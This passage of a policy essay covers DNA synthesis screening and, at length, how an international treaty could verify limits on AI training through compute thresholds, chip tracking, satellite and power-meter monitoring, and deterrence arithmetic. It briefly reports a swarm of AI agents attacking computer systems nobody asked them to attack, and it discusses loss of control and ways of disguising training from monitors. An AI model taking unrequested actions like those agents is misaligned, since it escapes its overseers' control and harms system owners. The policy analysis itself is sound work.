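Of these, only DNA orders can reliably give a warning before an experiment without anyone having to disclose it. Companies began screening orders voluntarily in the mid-2000s, after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). A supplier compares the order with sequences from dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is.

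On 5 November 2026 the White House issued much stronger rules, which take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded researchers must buy only from certified suppliers. Government testers will try to fool the screening systems, and suppliers must keep their records for at least eight years. Benchtop DNA printers must also refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised.

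Private buyers are exempt again, and suppliers that serve only them have little reason to pay for screening. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined American DNA makers in an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Bills are before both chambers. The DNA makers have a commercial reason to want a law, because careful suppliers now lose business to careless ones. An American law would still not bind foreign suppliers that sell only to foreign customers.

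AI makes this check more important. The July policy exempts most purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, and officials will only monitor developments there. But a design cannot infect anyone until somebody obtains the physical material to make it. A newly designed sequence may not resemble anything on screeners' lists, so they will need to judge what it might do.

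Colleagues are likely to become a weaker safeguard. If each of ten people on a project has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. If AI does most of the work and only two people remain, the chance falls to 19%. Automated laboratories could make up for some of this because their machines record every step, but only if someone outside the project has the right to read the records.

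Mirror life needs its own version of these checks because lists of known pathogens were not designed to cover it. For now the work requires large investments and unusual mirror-image materials, so a few funders and suppliers could notice a serious attempt. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports that scientists may also have found a way to detect mirror life. That could help find an escaped organism, but a ban has to work before one escapes. Watching suppliers is the better protection while there are few of them, but the UN advisers' forecast of falling costs suggests that their number will grow.

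## Limits on training advanced AI

Advanced AI, like mirror life, depends on specialised materials from a few suppliers. But hardly anyone has a use for mirror bacteria, while companies and governments are spending heavily on AI. The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. Limits on AI would therefore require states to give up something many of them badly want.

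To train an AI model, developers use computer chips to process huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The most capable models need thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, usually in one large data centre. Most proposals to limit AI focus on these chips because outsiders can count chips more easily than they can judge what a model can do.

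### What companies and governments agreed in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow AI progress, because those means did not yet exist, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown. Quartz reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had argued in June that several leading laboratories in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and that each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

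On 12 September the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan that day, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). It argues for slowing down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack.

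Amodei's plan has three steps, and only the first is a commitment. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits, and then their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. In November, Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. He also proposed an American law with a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, but he rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

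| Step | Status | What it would limit | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders' statements, 12 September | Voluntary | The pace of development | Outside evaluators, at Anthropic |
| Trump–Xi summit, from 24 September | Agreed | Nothing | Nobody |
| White House accord with six companies, 29 September | Voluntary | Nothing specific | The companies, through audits and board oversight |
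| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | Bill before the US Congress | Superintelligent AI and some systems leading to it | American authorities, within the United States |
| OpenAI's proposal, 30 November | Proposal | How far AI may exceed human ability | Laboratories would have to show that their safeguards were adequate |

At their summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Neither step restricts what either country may build, so there is nothing to verify, but the channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

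The White House accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI", a November 2026 article in Reason. As an American law, however, it could not give anyone the right to inspect a laboratory in China.

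OpenAI's leaders proposed that laboratories agree on limits that would rise as safeguards improved. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits, according to The Next Web's "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (November 2026). Anthropic replied that laboratories could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable. Any such measure also works only on models that a laboratory discloses. None of the five steps would give one country independent evidence about what another was training.

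### Setting a compute threshold

A compute threshold is a legal limit set by the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The number of chips needed to reach it is

chips = total operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds of training)

The H100, a widely used chip made by NVIDIA, can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it spends part of its time waiting for data or for other chips. At 40% efficiency it performs about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 3.5×10²¹ in 100 days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days.

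*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four named a threshold. One is a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent superintelligence. The others are Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

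| Proposal | Bans training above | H100 chips needed to reach that in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | 290 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ operations | 2,900 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ operations | 290,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ operations | 290,000 |

The highest of these limits is a thousand times the lowest. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. A ban on training above 10²⁷ operations would have allowed all of these models, so it would no longer restrain the systems that worry its supporters. A ban above 10²⁴ would leave a much wider margin, but inspectors would have to be able to find as few as 290 chips.

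The count can also miss part of what makes a model capable, because developers keep improving models after the main training run. Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower limit of 10²³ operations for this later work.

### Counting the chips

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced circuits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory the chips need. Inspectors at these factories could record each chip's serial number and follow it to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for such chips is not feasible today because it would be too large and complicated.

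Chips already in use are a harder problem. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100 chips could carry out about 34 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each at the same time.

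A chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI had located data centres holding only 15% of the total, although it was looking just for large sites. A treaty would require states to declare their chips. Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites, but they would then have to check that the declarations were complete.

To find undeclared sites, analysts can look for buildings with unusual cooling equipment, since AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat.

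| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | What is visible from outside | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water chillers, which are rare on a building this small | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and hotels | Often not |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | No |

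The 10-megawatt boundary comes from a test in which an automated classifier examined satellite images and recognised every data centre above that size but missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies can probably do better than a published experiment. But the table applies only if the operator is not trying to hide the data centre. If the operator is, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

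### How a threshold wears away

The 29,000 chips in the example above would make a large and fairly visible data centre. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, training an equally capable model would take about 4,800 chips next year and 800 the year after.

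After about seven months, the run would therefore need fewer than the 10,000 chips that satellites can usually find. After two years, it would easily fit in a data centre that looks like any other commercial building. Better chips would further reduce the number needed.

An AI training run that is too small to matter this year could matter a great deal in two years, whereas the nuclear tests that escape detection are also the least useful. A treaty could lower its threshold for training runs each year to keep up, from 10²⁶ to about 3×10²⁴ operations after two years, but this would bring many more ordinary businesses under inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

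The threshold's rate of erosion depends partly on the treaty. A study by Robi Rahman assumes that efficiency would improve only 1.5-fold a year under strict controls, because researchers could no longer test ideas in large experiments. At that rate, the capability in the example would still need about 12,900 chips after two years. A treaty might therefore need to restrict research on efficiency as well as large training runs. The research restrictions would be much harder to verify, because an improved training method can be a few pages of mathematics.

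### Checking a declared data centre

Inspectors at a declared site know where the chips are but need to find out how they are being used. A company may be allowed to run existing models for its customers (inference) but not to train new ones, and the same chips can do either.

Training and inference use electricity differently. About once a second during training, thousands of chips pause their shared calculations to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm because users' requests arrive at different times.

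*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm. It simulated the power use of a data centre that had declared only inference as its main work, in five-minute recordings with and without an undeclared training run. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the detection program caught at least 96% of runs while wrongly flagging 1% of the recordings without training. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

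The team then tried eight ways of disguising the training. Only one worked well against the program, and its strongest form went undetected in 73% of the five-minute recordings. But real training runs last for days or months, and over a full day the program detected 87% of these disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Most of the 13% it missed would probably have gone undetected however long the monitoring lasted. In a small experiment on real hardware, the disguise increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93%, so a 100-day run would last about 193 days.

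These are good results for such a cheap instrument, but the power recordings were simulated, and the 93% figure comes from a model thousands of times smaller than a leading one. The program also detects training only by its rhythm of power use, and some lawful work has a similar rhythm. A treaty that permitted small training runs would allow more such work. Inspectors would need a second method to settle doubtful cases.

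One such method is to make the chips keep tamper-evident records. In a 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The operator would keep enough information about each training run for an inspector to repeat a short piece of it and check whether the result matched the next snapshot. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If 5% of the chips at a site had done forbidden work, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

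Much of this hardware does not exist yet, and millions of chips already in use were built without it. Until it does, human inspectors could stay at the site with cameras and meters, as the Americans did at the Votkinsk missile plant. They could also ask for the chips to be switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown the most reliable fallback, because it is much easier to confirm that a building is drawing no power than what its computers are calculating. But like a ban on all motor vehicles, a shutdown would prevent much civilian use.

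Interviews could reveal what instruments miss, such as a project whose staff were forbidden to keep records. Whistleblowers matter most for undeclared sites. The 1,171 signatures on the July statement suggest that many AI researchers are willing to speak publicly about the risks. But signing a statement alongside colleagues takes less courage than exposing a state secret, and Biopreparat ran for sixteen years before one of its directors defected.

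### Searching the electricity grid

A developer can divide a training run among smaller groups of chips at different sites. Each group trains its own copy of the model and occasionally exchanges results with the others. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) asked whether monitoring power on the American electricity grid could reveal such groups.

Parshall began with 16 chips, the largest group that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, such a group draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes use. That is too much for an ordinary house, and a business with such a steady load stands out because most businesses use far less power at night. Utilities already look for patterns like this. In British Columbia, the power company used grid measurements to find illegal cannabis growers who were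 stealing electricity, and cut the theft by more than 80%. Many of those growers used about as much power as a 16-chip group.

If the chips share a meter with a much larger user of electricity, the readings may not reveal them, and inspectors would have to visit. Parshall estimated that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to hide 16 chips this way. He calculated how many random visits a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one group of hidden chips within two years.

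| Size of the secret run | Groups of 16 chips needed to finish in two years | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 13 | 24,112 |

American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year, so even the last figure is possible. Hurrying would not improve a violator's chances, because finishing in 100 days instead of two years would take about seven times as many sites.

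Better algorithms would make inspection even harder. If they improved sixfold each year, a training run that had needed 131 groups would need about four after two years. By Parshall's method, inspectors would then have to make about 62,000 visits a year. For his main figures, he also assumes that an inspector who visits the right site always finds the chips, and he leaves out sites that generate their own electricity.

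The largest assumption behind grid monitoring is that the authorities can trust the meters. That is reasonable when a government is looking for a private company that has broken its law, but a foreign government would have to rely on readings from the state it suspected or install its own meters across that state's grid. Those meters would show how much power every large factory and military base was using. Grid monitoring is therefore a good way for a country to enforce a treaty at home but a poor way to prove to a rival that it has done so.

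### What a violator would gain

Parshall's paper uses the rule given earlier, that detection deters cheating when its probability is at least G/(G + L). For AI, the size of G, the gain from cheating, is disputed because people disagree about whether the first country to build a much more capable system would gain an advantage its rivals could never overcome.

The main argument that a lead in AI would be decisive is that AI can speed up AI research. If a country's automated researchers made progress three times as fast as its rival's human ones, its lead would grow by two months every month. It might then use its AI to break into its rival's computers or design new weapons before the rival caught up. President Trump has put this view simply: "Whoever wins with AI wins" (quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)).

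There are good reasons to expect a smaller advantage. The efficiency gains that make a treaty hard to enforce also help the country that is behind, which can match last year's model with a sixth of the computation. New weapons still have to be built and tested. A rival with nuclear missiles on submarines would still be able to retaliate unless AI found a way to stop them. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from getting them. The comparison is imperfect because AI, unlike an atomic bomb, could help design its own successor.

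A third possibility is that the makers of such a system could not control it. If they have a chance q of losing control, and losing control would do harm C to their own country, successful cheating is worth (1 − q)G − qC instead of G.

| What the government expects | Value of successful cheating | Chance of timely detection needed, if L is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting monopoly | 90 | 90% |
| A brief lead | 10 | 50% |
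| A lasting monopoly, with a 50% chance of losing control at a cost of 100 | −5 | None |
| The same, with a 5% chance of losing control | 80.5 | 89% |

An inspection system that caught 87% of violators, the figure from the power-meter study, would deter a government that expected cheating to bring a brief lead, but not one that expected a lasting monopoly. A government that was seriously worried about losing control of its AI might comply without inspection. Sharing information about AI incidents may therefore help a future agreement more than it seems to, because evidence that these systems are hard to control makes cheating less attractive.

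The penalty for cheating may also grow with the gain. A country that believed its rival was about to gain a permanent monopoly might sabotage the project or even go to war. If L rose to 90 along with G, the required chance of detection would fall back to 50%. But relying on the threat of war to enforce a treaty is dangerous, especially if some alarms are false.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the belief that superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage is a reason not to race to build it. Racing to build something that powerful risks war between great powers and loss of control, so both countries would do better by holding back together. They call this a trust dilemma because each side prefers to comply as long as it expects the other to, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating even if the other complies.

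Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 5, racing together 2, and holding back while the other races 0. If a country thinks its rival will comply with probability r, its expected payoff is 10r from restraint and 2 + 3r from racing. It should hold back if r is at least 2/7, or about 29%. Verification would then mainly serve to reassure each country that the other is complying, and fairly modest evidence might be enough.

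The argument holds only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. A government confident that it could control the system might value winning alone at 20, and no reassurance would then persuade it to hold back. The two governments may also disagree about the risk of losing control. Xi said at the summit that AI must always remain "under human control", but a public statement like this does not show how likely he thinks a loss of control is.

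### Better monitoring is also better spying

Daley argues that better monitoring also enables better spying, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. AI makes this worse in one respect, because a trained model is a computer file that an inspector could copy, whereas an inspector who learned the dimensions of a Soviet missile did not obtain the missile itself. Inspectors with close access might also see the training methods, customers' data and military work running on the same chips.

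An outside power meter avoids most of this. It shows roughly when a facility is training and how much power it uses, but reveals nothing about the model. The X-ray machine at Votkinsk was similarly limited. Chips that recorded only a short code for each piece of work would also reveal less than a visit from an engineer. But the more often a meter's readings left doubt, the more often inspectors would have to ask for a closer look.

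The prospects for limiting AI training depend on its scale. As long as the most advanced training takes place in a few dozen very large buildings, inspectors can concentrate on those, much as they do on nuclear plants. If a few hundred chips become enough for such training, inspectors will have to enter ordinary businesses in every part of the economy. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, AI would then clearly belong in the dead zone with drones and biotechnology.

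Export policy creates another difficulty. In his September plan, Amodei asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chip-making equipment to China. China's commerce ministry objected (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In November Amodei again called for keeping export controls while pursuing cooperation with China on safety. The controls slow China's progress and would make its chips easier to count. But if China cannot buy the chips whether or not it complies, the United States cannot punish a violation by cutting off sales, and China has less reason to accept inspectors. Offering to relax the controls in return for verified limits would give China something to lose, but would also let it acquire more chips.

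### Is an agreement feasible?

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, called a slowdown "literally impossible" in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, and predicted that Elon Musk would never slow down. Company leaders did endorse the idea in the September statements, though this proves little about whether the companies will act on it. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, was more measured in her doubts, telling ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing.

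The National Institute for Public Policy has warned about Chinese cheating. A history of violations is a good reason to reject a treaty that relies on China's word, as the Biological Weapons Convention relied on the Soviet Union's. It is a weaker reason to reject a treaty with inspections, since their purpose is to let countries that don't trust each other check compliance. The United States would also have to convince China that it was complying, and several American companies have more advanced AI training programmes than most countries do.

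Mauricio Baker and colleagues were cautiously hopeful in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which identified six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each method had only a 50% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. An undeclared site would have no attached devices, and the remaining four methods would all miss a violation there about 6% of the time.

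Those percentages show why several mediocre checks can be better than one good one, but they are too optimistic for a state determined to cheat. A government that can silence its staff can probably also interfere with its chips, so the methods would tend to fail together. Baker and colleagues stress that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, argues that governments need not wait for verification technology, because inspectors with more access can often substitute for missing devices. This is true in principle, so the obstacle today is more political than technical. But rival states have usually refused to grant such access.

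Koopmanschap and Barten also do not explain how China and the United States would verify that the other was enforcing the rules at home, or what either should do after finding a violation. Inspectors can watch a missile being destroyed, which removes the threat, but if a government had trained a forbidden model, nobody could prove that it had deleted every copy. Violations therefore have to be detected before the training run is finished. Eight years of warning about the 9M729 missile did not produce an effective response. A 100-day training run would leave about three months to detect the violation, agree on what it meant and persuade the violator to stop.
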